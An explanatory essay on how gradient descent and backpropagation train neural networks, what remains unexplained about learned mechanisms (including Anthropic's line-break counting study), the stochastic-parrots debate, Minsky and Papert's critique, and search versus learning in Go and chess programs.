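# Gradient descent as a way to build intelligent systems and as a source of understanding: the gap between engineering and science in deep learning

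## What is gradient descent, and what does it leave unexplained?

Gradient descent is a procedure for finding numbers that make a measured error small. It starts from a guess, computes which small change to the numbers would reduce the error fastest, makes that change, and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Engineers use variants of it to train neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants.

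A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The input, such as an image or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a matrix (a grid of numbers), applies a simple operation such as replacing every negative value with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Most of the parameters are entries in these matrices. The last layer gives the output, which might be a label for the image or a probability for each word that could come next. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

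The loss is a single number that measures the model's error on some data. During training, gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce the loss. Inference is the use of the trained model. The parameters are usually fixed during inference, so a chatbot ordinarily answers each user with the same parameters it used for the previous one.

### The update rule

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little while the others stayed where they were. Since the gradient points uphill, the procedure moves the other way:

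new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

The step size, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that people choose before training.

The simplest case has one parameter and one data point. Suppose we want the function y = wx to equal 6 when x is 2, so the answer is w = 3. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at any w is 8w − 24. If w starts at 0, the loss is 36 and the slope is −24. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 2.4, then to 2.88, then to 2.976, and the loss falls to 1.44, 0.058 and 0.002.

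With a step size of 0.3, the same rule fails. The first three steps take w to 7.2, then −2.88, then about 11.2, and the loss climbs from 36 to 71 to 138 and keeps growing without limit. Each step multiplies the distance between w and 3 by 1 − 8 × (step size), which is 0.2 for a step size of 0.1 and −1.4 for a step size of 0.3. Any step size above 0.25 makes the distance grow. Large networks have a similar limit, but it is much harder to work out.

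For convex (bowl-shaped) losses like this one, mathematicians can guarantee in advance how well the procedure will do. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result. Let L be a bound on how quickly the slope can change, and let R be the distance from the starting point to the best answer. With a step size of 1/L, the loss after k steps exceeds the best possible loss by at most 2LR²/(k + 4). In the example, L is 8, and a step size of 1/8 happens to reach w = 3 in one step.

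The loss of a deep network is not bowl-shaped, so this guarantee does not apply. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that gradient descent works on such networks anyway, and works better than classical theory can guarantee or explain.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) describes several ways in which large training runs also depart from the plain rule. Computing the loss over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so the software makes a noisy estimate of the gradient from a small sample, called a mini-batch. It then averages recent gradients to smooth out the noise and reshapes the result before taking the step. AdamW, for years the usual method, rescales each parameter's slope by a running estimate of its typical size. Muon, which has displaced AdamW as the main method in openly documented frontier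 models since 2025, treats each matrix as a whole and evens out the strength of the update across its directions.

Most recipes add weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so training does not head exactly for the lowest loss. By Apte's formula, with the customary decay setting of 0.1, w in the example above settles at about 2.963 rather than 3. People keep weight decay because it steadies training and tends to give a better final loss in large models. All these variants compute a gradient and then take a small step, and all are commonly called gradient descent.

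### Backpropagation

A student can find the slope of (2w − 6)² by hand. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), requires a slope for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters at every step. Nudging each parameter in turn and rerunning the network to measure the change in loss would take more than a trillion forward passes for a single update, and would give only approximate slopes.

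Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one forward pass and one backward pass. It relies on the chain rule of calculus, by which slopes multiply when one operation feeds another. The example breaks into three operations, u = 2w, v = u − 6, and loss = v². Starting from w = 0, the forward pass gives u = 0, v = −6 and a loss of 36. The backward pass starts with the slope of the loss with respect to v, which is 2v, or −12. Subtracting 6 doesn't change the slope, so the slope for u is also −12. Doubling w contributes a factor of 2, so the slope for w is −24, as before. The software does the same for a network with billions of parameters. It stores the intermediate values from the forward pass, then works through the operations in reverse order, multiplying by each local slope and adding the contributions wherever one value fed several later operations.

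Because the reverse pass handles each connection between operations once, computing the whole gradient takes a fixed multiple of the computation needed for the loss, however many parameters there are. Gasnikov and colleagues credit this theorem to Kim, Nesterov and Cherkassky in 1984, with related ideas from several others between 1964 and 1983. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the multiple below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives 4 to 5 as a common figure. The reverse pass also needs those stored values, which take up memory. In large networks memory becomes the bottleneck, so engineers often discard some of the values and recompute them when the reverse pass reaches them.

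Operations such as "replace negative values with zero" have a kink where no slope exists, but software returns a number there anyway. Gasnikov and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the function |t| − |t|, which is zero everywhere and so has slope zero. If a program picks a slope of 1 for one copy of |t| at the kink and −1 for the other, the chain rule gives 2 instead of 0. Bolte and Pauwels later described what the software computes in such cases and showed that it is good enough for proofs that training converges.

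### What people choose, and what nobody writes

Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task (the objective that the loss measures) and a learning rule. People choose all four. The table compares the toy example with the main training phase of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| | Toy example | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | y = wx | 61 layers, each passing on lists of 7,168 numbers; 384 optional "expert" blocks per layer, of which 6 run for any given token |
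| Data | the point (2, 6) | 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents |
| Objective | small squared error | accurate prediction of the text that comes next |
| Learning rule | plain gradient descent, step size 0.1, start at w = 0 | Muon for most parameters and AdamW for the rest; step size rising to 0.0002 and ending at 0.00002 |
| Result of training | one number, close to 3 | 1.6 trillion numbers |

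The choices matter even in the toy example. The point (2, 6) lies on both y = 3x and y = x + 4. Gradient descent finds the first line only because whoever chose the form y = wx had already ruled out the second.

Nobody writes the entries in the bottom row. Fleuret's lecture slides, *The Path to AI*, include a complete image classifier and its training loop in sixteen lines of code. The code specifies a network with 105,506 parameters (a total calculated from the layer sizes) but contains none of their values. For a much larger model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training on 45 trillion tokens in batches of 100.6 million, which works out at roughly 447,000 updates. The rule produced each update without a human decision about any individual parameter. Developers usually then train a language model further, using examples they select and rewards they choose for good answers, but gradient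 descent still sets the parameters.

Developers describe their position in much the same terms. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that this is an odd position to be in. People normally reverse engineer a device because somebody else built it and kept the design secret, but these developers have to reverse engineer their own product because nobody ever had its design in mind.

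### Three things one might understand

The claim that nobody understands neural networks is too vague to assess, because there are at least three things to understand. The first is the update rule. The second is the course of training, which includes how the parameters and the loss change, why training succeeds or fails, and why it ends at one set of parameters when others would also fit the data. The third is the learned algorithm, the method by which the trained network turns an input into an output.

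In the toy example, all of them are easy to see. The update rule replaces w with w − 0.1 × (8w − 24). During training, the distance between w and 3 shrinks to a fifth of its previous value at every step. The learned algorithm is "multiply by three".

Even for a large network, the update rule is fully known, because someone has to write it into the code. The course of training is not fully understood, although researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss value. Few other sciences allow such complete measurement. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, because a vast number of quantities change together and affect one another in ways that depend on the data and the hyperparameters. They also concede that theory does little to guide practice at present, and that engineers found most of today's methods by trial and error. This concession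 carries some weight because they are arguing that a theory of training is on its way.

While DeepSeek's engineers were training the V4 models, the loss would suddenly spike. Going back to an earlier saved state helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The team traced them to extreme values in the expert blocks, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. Choosing the experts using slightly out-of-date parameters worked, as did capping certain internal values at 10. *DeepSeek-V4* leaves a full theoretical account of why these remedies work as "an open question for now". The developers reported no instability in the later *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* run, but that does not explain the earlier spikes.

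Researchers know even less about the algorithm a network learns. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a study of networks built to be easier to read, opens by acknowledging that researchers "still understand very little" about how neural networks work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the learned algorithms by examining a network's internals, but so far they have recovered them mostly for small pieces of behaviour.

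Researchers can understand how training proceeds without understanding the algorithm a model learns, and vice versa. They might predict a language model's final loss to two decimal places without knowing how the model does addition, or work out its addition method in full without knowing why training produced that method rather than another. Simon and colleagues compare the study of training to physics and the study of learned mechanisms to biology, and they expect each to need the other.

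The engineering-science gap is the difference between what people can make a learned system do and what they can explain or predict about it. People can build a network using the update rule and design choices found by trial and error, but to explain the network they need to know how training proceeded and what algorithm it learned.

Gradient descent sets every parameter of a machine that can write, program and prove theorems. This raises the questions of whether the procedure is part of how the machine thinks or only part of how it is made, and how far scientific understanding of such machines lags behind the ability to build them.

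## Is the process that builds a network the same thing as the network's thinking?

A chatbot's parameters ordinarily stay fixed while it answers a question, so gradient descent is not running. In this sense, building a network and using it are different events. Some networks may carry out a form of gradient descent inside the forward pass, but that would be part of the algorithm they had learned.

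Developers train language models to predict the next token, and critics often infer from this that the models do nothing else and therefore cannot reason. Kelsey Piper's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article in the magazine The Argument, calls this conclusion "highbrow misinformation", meaning claims that are rarely false as worded but still mislead.

### The argument that they differ

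The argument against the critics' inference has three premises and a conclusion.

1. An optimiser such as gradient descent favours structures for the results they produce.
2. Structures that work in different ways can produce the same results.
3. To explain how a structure works is to say what sets it apart from others that would have produced the same results.
4. Therefore, a description of the optimiser and its objective is not an explanation of how the structure works.

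A small change to the toy example shows how different structures can do equally well. Suppose the model has two parameters instead of the single w, so that y = abx, and the target is still 6 when x is 2. The loss is zero whenever a times b equals 3. From a = 1 and b = 2, gradient descent with very small steps ends near a = 1.36 and b = 2.20. From a = 0.5 and b = 4, it ends near a = 0.74 and b = 4.04. Both runs start with the function y = 2x and end with y = 3x and zero loss, so the loss doesn't favor either final pair of values.

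Language models are a less trivial case. An n-gram model, an older kind of language model, is a table of how often each word followed the previous few words in a collection of text. It predicts the next word by looking up these frequencies. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can also predict the next word, but it has no such table. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that "stitching together" word sequences fairly described the n-gram models of 2010, but argues that critics went on to apply the description to machines that work differently.

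Training on prediction doesn't prove that a model reasons either, since such training can yield a frequency table. *Against LLM Reductionism* recommends caution about both inferences because next-token training profoundly shapes what a model writes, but we can't infer from it how the model works or which abilities can arise.

### Evolution and the nested levels

Training a network is usually compared to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever helped organisms to reproduce, and it produced brains that can do arithmetic. A person adding up a bill isn't thinking about reproduction, even indirectly, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy.

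*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, expands this comparison into levels, in which each optimisation process builds the one below it and the last builds the machinery that does the thinking.

| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer optimiser | evolution, which favours reproduction | a company, which seeks profit |
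| Learning process | prediction of the next sensation | prediction of the next token |
| What learning produces | a model of the world, with facts such as "tigers pounce" | probably also a model of the world |
| Low-level mechanism | patterns of activity in neurons, some of them doughnut-shaped in the cells that track location | patterns of activity in the network, some of them helical |

Alexander thinks people who call a language model "just a next-token predictor" are applying a true description of how it learns to how it thinks. Calling a mathematician "just a survival-and-reproduction machine" would be the same mistake. He also claims that humans are predictors on every level where language models are. This claim relies on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. If the theory is wrong, he loses this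 parallel between people and models, but the distinction between an objective and a mechanism still holds because it does not depend on how brains learn.

Alexander partly admits a weakness in the comparison with evolution, conceding that the simple version mixes up two levels. Evolution corresponds to the company, and gradient descent to the learning that goes on during a life. The difference matters because evolution can pass on very little information. The human genome has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, so it would fit in less than a gigabyte. That is far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution could supply only a body, some instincts and a capacity to learn, and leave the rest to experience. Gradient descent edits the network directly and can revise every parameter at every step.

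Gradient descent also uses more information than evolution does. In evolution, variants arise and the successful ones leave descendants. Backpropagation uses the network's intermediate values, so each update depends on both the answer and how the network reached it. The two versions of y = abx give identical outputs at the start, but a single step of size 0.01 changes the product of a and b from 2 to 2.41 in one and to 3.31 in the other.

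The premise that an optimiser favours structures for their results is slightly too simple for gradient descent, but the conclusion still holds because many different networks have equally low loss. The comparison with evolution shows that a mechanism can differ from the objective that produced it, but it is a poor guide to how much they will differ. Natural selection influences how a person does sums only through a genome, a childhood and years of schooling, whereas the main phase of training adjusts a language model's parameters directly to reduce prediction error. We should therefore expect the model's machinery to serve prediction much more closely than human arithmetic serves reproduction.

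### How Claude predicts a line break

For the low-level mechanism, Alexander cites *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where a line of text will end. A line break is a token, so predicting one is literally next-token prediction.

Much of the text in training data, such as old emails and source code, has a maximum line width. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of integers, one per token, that don't show how many characters each token contains. To predict the break correctly, it needs the width of the earlier lines, the number of characters so far on the current line, and the length of the next word. In the researchers' main example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the last one, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42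 characters. The word "aluminum", with its space and full stop, needs ten more, so a line break should come first. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

To test Haiku, the researchers replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

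For each token, the network maintains a long list of numbers that successive layers add to. One can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The researchers averaged the points for all tokens 1 character into a line, then for all tokens 2 characters in, and so on up to 150. The 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. The point moves along this curve as the number of characters in the line grows.

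A curve is a sensible compromise. If the counts lay on a straight line, the network would have to use very large numbers or place neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them. Giving each count its own dimension would use up 150 dimensions for one small task. Winding the counts through just six dimensions keeps neighbours distinguishable. The researchers could easily have missed the curve, because a simple linear formula recovers the character count from the network's internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit), even though the counts do not lie on a line.

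The network builds the curve with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Several heads in the first layer make a rough estimate. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens since the last break by the average token length, about four characters, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. Heads in the next layer make the estimate more precise.

The network represents the width of the previous line on a curve similar to the one for the character count. Certain attention heads, called boundary heads, transform the two curves so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. An attention head measures how well two lists of numbers match by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products, so the match is strongest when the line is almost full, whatever its width. A single head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters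 from 17, but the network has several heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the distances that matter.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary is enough to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, such a boundary scored 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

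The curve could be present without the model using it, so the researchers altered it to see whether the model's behavior changed. They first erased the dimensions that contain the curve at one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. Then, in the aluminum example, they subtracted the average pattern for 42 characters and added the pattern for another count. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

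The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to predict a way of fooling the model, which is better evidence for the account than explaining a success afterwards. Some of the counting heads, which normally link one line break to the previous one, also respond to the characters "@@", which can mark where a new count should begin in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without altering the line's length disrupted the prediction of a line break, to which the model had originally given a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 two-character insertions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols from code, and the disruption correlated with how far each insertion diverted the heads.

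Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that span several tokens. They also studied only one model, made by their own employer. Other researchers have since found related structure elsewhere. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer through training on synthetic text with a fixed line width. The counting curve emerges fairly abruptly, together with accurate predictions. Erasing the relevant dimensions early in training has no effect, and the network comes to depend on them only as the curve forms. In this case, gradient descent runs for a while before the mechanism exists.

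*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) cautions against treating a neat helix as the one right way to count. It compares two ways of further training the same model: on the line-break task itself, or to bring its internal curve closer to an idealised helix. Training on the task left an average error of 4.6 characters, against 7.3 for training on the shape. Yet across the full range of counts, the more accurate model's curve was hardly closer to the idealised helix than the original model's (an R² of 0.19 against 0.18).

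### What the argument leaves open

In the line-break study, Haiku computes a quantity that appears nowhere in its input, compares it with another, and uses the difference to predict whether a line break comes next. This refutes one simple idea of what "next-token predictor" means, that the model just looks up how often a break follows the last few tokens.

This does not show that Haiku is thinking. A mechanical typewriter rings a bell when the carriage nears the margin, which also depends on a count of characters and a line width, and nobody says the typewriter thinks. The process and product argument shows only that the training objective does not fully determine the mechanism a network learns. Whether that mechanism counts as thought depends on what it is and on what one means by thought. Alexander's claim that a model's higher-level processes "look like good, normal thinking" goes well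 beyond what a study of line breaks can support. It is safer to claim, as he also does, that learning by prediction is no reason to deny that a model thinks.

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "next-token predictor", which can refer to a model's training, its output or its inner workings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current language models are next-token predictors in the straightforward sense that this is the form of their output. But it rejects the inference that the training objective limits what the finished system can do. If software lets a model's output run programs or search for information, and feeds the results back as input, then predicting tokens becomes a way of choosing actions. The form of the output also tells us little about the process that produces it, since a person who could communicate only by picking one letter at a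 time could still be writing a proof.

### The "stochastic parrots" objection

A better objection concerns what text can teach, not the mechanism. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on linguistic form (the words and characters themselves) cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between form and communicative intent, or what a speaker is trying to get across.

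Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps the line. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but by listening it learns to predict the replies well enough to impersonate one of the correspondents in small talk. Then the other correspondent invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked and what might improve it. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus could not follow the instructions, because it has learned which signals follow which but not what a word like "coconut" refers to. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this view its popular name by calling a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches word sequences together according to probabilities and without reference to meaning.

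Bender and Koller's claim covers every mechanism that training on form could produce, including the counting curve, so the process and product argument does not answer it. Their claim does not require a network's inner workings to resemble its training objective. *polly wants a better argument*, an essay against them, acknowledges that they considered the representations inside neural networks and held that these do not qualify as meanings because they lack interpretations.

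This is partly right. Suppose people in two different possible worlds would write exactly the same texts. A network trained on those texts from the same starting point would have the same loss, gradients and final parameters in both worlds, so nothing inside it could depend on which world it was in. How serious this limit is depends on how much of the world affects what people write.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the hypothetical example of doctors who write case histories of a new disease that they don't understand. They only have to record what happens to each patient, but a system that has to predict the next line of the record needs something closer to a theory of the disease. A predictor might therefore learn more than the writers know. The example shows what very good prediction would require,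 but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find the theory rather than just the fact that "cough" and "fever" often appear together.

The sceptics' specific predictions have fared badly. According to the discussion of *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Bender and Koller wrote that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. Current models do this easily. This is strong evidence against the idea that training on text sets a low ceiling on performance. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models don't mean anything by their words, because a sceptic can always reply that the model gives the right answer without meaning anything by it. But a claim that no performance could count against can't help predict what the next model will be able to do.

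Some researchers have therefore tried to state a version that experiments could refute. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) defines a "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", on which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. The paper tests a model on tasks that resemble invented languages, where familiar word patterns should help less, and reports evidence of abstraction that depends on meaning. If the result holds up, it would refute the strong hypothesis but would not affect Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

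Another version of the objection holds that a learner can find out what causes what only by intervening in the world and seeing what happens, which static text doesn't allow. Text does contain many reports of other people's interventions, which weakens the point. The objection also applies less and less to the systems companies now build, since these can run code, observe the result and try again. *polly wants a better argument* makes a similar complaint about grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. Read charitably, the original grounding argument was about one way of training, but people now use it to dismiss all language models, including some that meet its own criteria for grounding.

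The parrot metaphor still has defenders. Bender argued the sceptical side in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), a public debate with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. *In defense of stochastic parrots* stresses that a real parrot can mimic speech impressively without a human grasp of what the words mean, so skill at producing language does not settle whether a chatbot understands. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the metaphor no longer fully fits models that write out intermediate steps, because they can gain information from their own output and parrots cannot. The paper still finds the comparison apt in one respect, since even very advanced models are not reliably bound to the truth.

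*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the standard by which Bender and Koller judge language models inadequate. Following the linguist Mańczak, it holds that a language is the totality of its texts, organised by frequency, and that certain theories, not language itself, require "grounded meaning". On this view, a system that learns only the relations between words has learned the language. This defence is limited, since the paper also calls language models imperfect tools because they model only language. Whether a model has also learned about coconuts, diseases or line widths is then a separate question, and answering it requires examining the particular network.

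## Can gradient descent build a whole thinker, or only its parts?

A network can contain real mechanisms, such as the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without being a thinker. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led early AI research at MIT, held that trained networks make good components but that thinking also requires an organisation to coordinate them. They believed that evolution supplied this organisation in brains and that engineers would have to supply much of it in machines.

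### Why Minsky and Papert expected large networks to fail

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert studied a simple learning machine called the perceptron. It runs a fixed set of small tests on an image, multiplies each result by a weight, and answers "yes" if the sum exceeds a threshold. Learning changes only the weights and the threshold.

One of their theorems shows that a perceptron can't reliably classify drawings by whether they are all in one piece if each of its tests covers only a small patch of the image. Take a long figure in two pieces. Changing either its left end or its right end joins the pieces, but changing both separates them again. To answer correctly, the perceptron needs a total at or below the threshold for the original figure and above it after either change alone. No test covers both ends, so making both changes raises the total by the sum of the two increases,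 and the perceptron wrongly answers "yes". No choice of weights avoids this, so training can't help.

Minsky and Papert did not oppose machines that learn, but they argued that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". A well-known theorem guaranteed that a perceptron would eventually find suitable weights if any existed, but a machine that tried every setting in turn would also find them, so what mattered was speed. They answered the objection that people can learn anything by saying that brains and cultures already have a great deal of structure, and that infants take years to become general learners. They also noted that experimental machines did well on very simple problems, got rapidly worse on harder ones, and usually gained little from being larger or running longer.

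By 1988 backpropagation had revived research on multilayer networks, now called connectionism, and Minsky and Papert reissued their book with a new epilogue. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) discussed a network he nicknamed Exor, which had learned to detect whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different. A perceptron that only weighs the two inputs cannot do this, again because if changing either input from zero to one is enough for a "yes", changing both raises the total further. Exor could do it because it had an extra layer, but it needed 2,232 training repetitions to learn a task with only four possible input pairs.

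Papert saw the task as teaching one network two lessons, to output "yes" for one-zero and "yes" for zero-one. Each is much easier to learn alone. *Perceptrons* had proved that in some cases the combination can be harder than its parts by an arbitrarily large factor. Papert suspected that connectionism was "built on quicksand", because all its results came from toy problems and no theory showed that networks would keep working at realistic sizes.

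The epilogue adds an argument about doing several things at once, which Minsky (1990) quotes at length in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*. If all the parts of a network interact, two tasks that run through it at the same time will usually interfere with each other. Dividing the network stops the interference but leaves less machinery for each task. If the network is split in half for two tasks, and each half is split again for subtasks, each subtask has at most a quarter of the network.

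Minsky concluded that a mind must consist of many specialised "agencies". A person who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, sense the movements involved, recall how giving usually goes and make assumptions about Mary's motives. Minsky thought different agencies would hold these representations and further agencies would manage them. He wrote that solving a hard problem means considering alternatives, following each of them some way, comparing the results, and returning to the starting point without forgetting what one found. He called this thinking, and it requires somewhere to store partial results without mixing them up. The networks of 1990 had very little storage of this kind.

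Minsky also expected opacity to limit learning. When knowledge is spread across all the weights, the system has no separate pieces to reuse in forming new ideas, so uniform networks "should eventually start to fail" as problems grow. He allowed that this might happen only beyond any size people would need. He also granted that one huge network could in principle learn everything, because evolution was itself "one great learning-search", but evolution had taken a billion years and, by his count, octillions of lives.

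### What happened when networks grew

For practical purposes, the prediction about scale has failed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with well over a trillion parameters, is a stack of broadly similar layers, and the main phase of its training had a single objective. Networks of this kind write working programs and prove theorems. Minsky's claim hasn't been refuted outright, because "eventually" doesn't specify a size, but for the same reason it was never much use as a forecast.

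Some of his narrower claims were easier to test. He wrote that a trained network can do only what it has learned to do, and that giving it a new function would generally mean changing all its weights. A user can now switch a language model from translating to debugging with one sentence, without changing its weights. He also doubted that networks could generally parse the nested phrases of ordinary language. Current models routinely handle both these and nested computer code. Papert was also wrong about connectionism's influence, which he expected to come less from its ideas than from making people notice the problems it avoided.

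The evidence on memory supports Minsky better. He said that uniform networks couldn't handle recursion (a procedure that calls itself) without adequate short-term memory, and that adding memory might fix the problem easily. Transformers have such a memory. While the model writes, the software keeps internal results for every earlier token, and attention heads retrieve them. Engineers designed this memory, so some prior structure did prove necessary. But it was far more general than the structure Minsky had in mind, because nobody had to design an agency for grammar or for social motives.

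Training can also organise the parts it creates. In Haiku's line-break mechanism, gradient descent produced attention heads that do different jobs and later parts of the network that combine their results. The example is small, but it counts against the view that training can make only the parts and someone else must put them together.

The theorems in *Perceptrons* were correct, but it was a mistake to expect similar limits to apply to multilayer networks, for which neither side had a theory. Papert wanted researchers to presume that a new kind of network might have the old problems until somebody proved otherwise. This is a reasonable standard for mathematical claims, but it led him to expect failure when nobody knew the answer.

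Papert's complaint about explanation has held up better. He accused both connectionists and their rivals of a "category error", supposing that a mechanism common to many systems explains and unifies them all. He pointed out that an account of how life began doesn't tell us why tigers have stripes. Similarly, gradient descent trained both the best Go programs and today's chatbots, but that alone explains very little about how either works. This is another form of the process and product argument. In the *Foreword* to a later reissue of *Perceptrons*, Bottou (2017) suggested that deep learning research was probably still missing whatever Minsky and Papert had understood.

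### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, came to the opposite view about design. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more and more computation eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones. In each case, Sutton says, the built-in knowledge helped at first and later held progress back.

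Minsky thought the brain's abilities came from thousands of specialised subsystems and had no simple explanation. Sutton similarly calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", but they disagree about what engineers should build. Minsky wanted people to design and balance the subsystems and let learning fill in the details, while Sutton wants people to build only the general methods that can discover such complexity.

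The essay names two methods of this kind, learning and search, where search means exploring possible moves or plans before choosing one. It doesn't claim that learning is enough by itself, though people often cite it in favour of simply training larger networks. Board games are useful for examining what each method contributes, because researchers can run the same player with and without its search.

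### Go with search and chess without it

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind that learned entirely from games against itself. The program's neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

A separate program, written by people, uses the network to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations through repeated simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. It runs the network on that position, then adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the path. To decide which branch to follow, the program gives each move a score:

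average result so far + constant × network's probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose the constant is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. The network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3. A has had 60 visits with an average result of 0.2, and B has had 40 with an average of 0.5. The scores are about 0.31 for A and 0.57 for B, so the next simulation explores B. If these averages hold, B will eventually have more visits than A. The program plays the most visited move, so looking ahead leads it to play B even though the network initially favoured A.

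After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search. The network alone, playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, so with a lead of 2,130 points the version with search would almost certainly win. The network alone was still a strong player, rated just below the earlier version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which had a rating of 3,144 and did use search.

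The tree search supplies much of what Minsky thought networks lacked. It stores partial results separately, compares alternatives and returns to the starting position without losing what it has found. Gradient descent produced none of the search code. But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of good organisation, because the search also uses far more computation by running the network many times for each move. The search procedure is short and contains no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, which fits Sutton's lesson as well as Minsky's.

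The program also used search during training, before every move of its self-play games. Gradient descent then adjusted the network to predict each game's winner and the moves the search had selected. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which produced better moves for the network to train on.

If a network can learn to imitate a search, it might eventually do without one. Ruoss, Delétang, Medapati and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to evaluate the legal moves in each position, which produced about 15 billion evaluations. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations, then had it play the move it rated highest, without exploring what might follow.

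The network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength. It did less well against other programs. In the researchers' own tournament, it was rated 2,299, while its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2,706 with a twentieth of a second per position. At those ratings, the network could expect roughly 9% of the points in a match between the two.

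When several moves all looked almost certain to win, the network could also fail to finish the game, because it rated them all as good and had no plan to follow. The researchers added a rule that let Stockfish choose among the top moves in these cases, so their player still used some search, but only when the game was nearly won.

The chess result shows that a network can play strongly without an explicit search when it chooses a move. But Stockfish had already done a vast amount of search to produce the training data, so the result doesn't show that search was unnecessary. Gradient descent moved some of the benefit of that search into the network's parameters. This works well where someone can search beforehand over situations like those the network will meet, and chess positions are unusually easy to produce and judge in bulk.

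### Learning to work through a problem

A language model can work on a problem over several forward passes by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text serves as working memory, in which the model can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again. Companies train "reasoning models" to use this memory well through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without supplying an example of the right steps.

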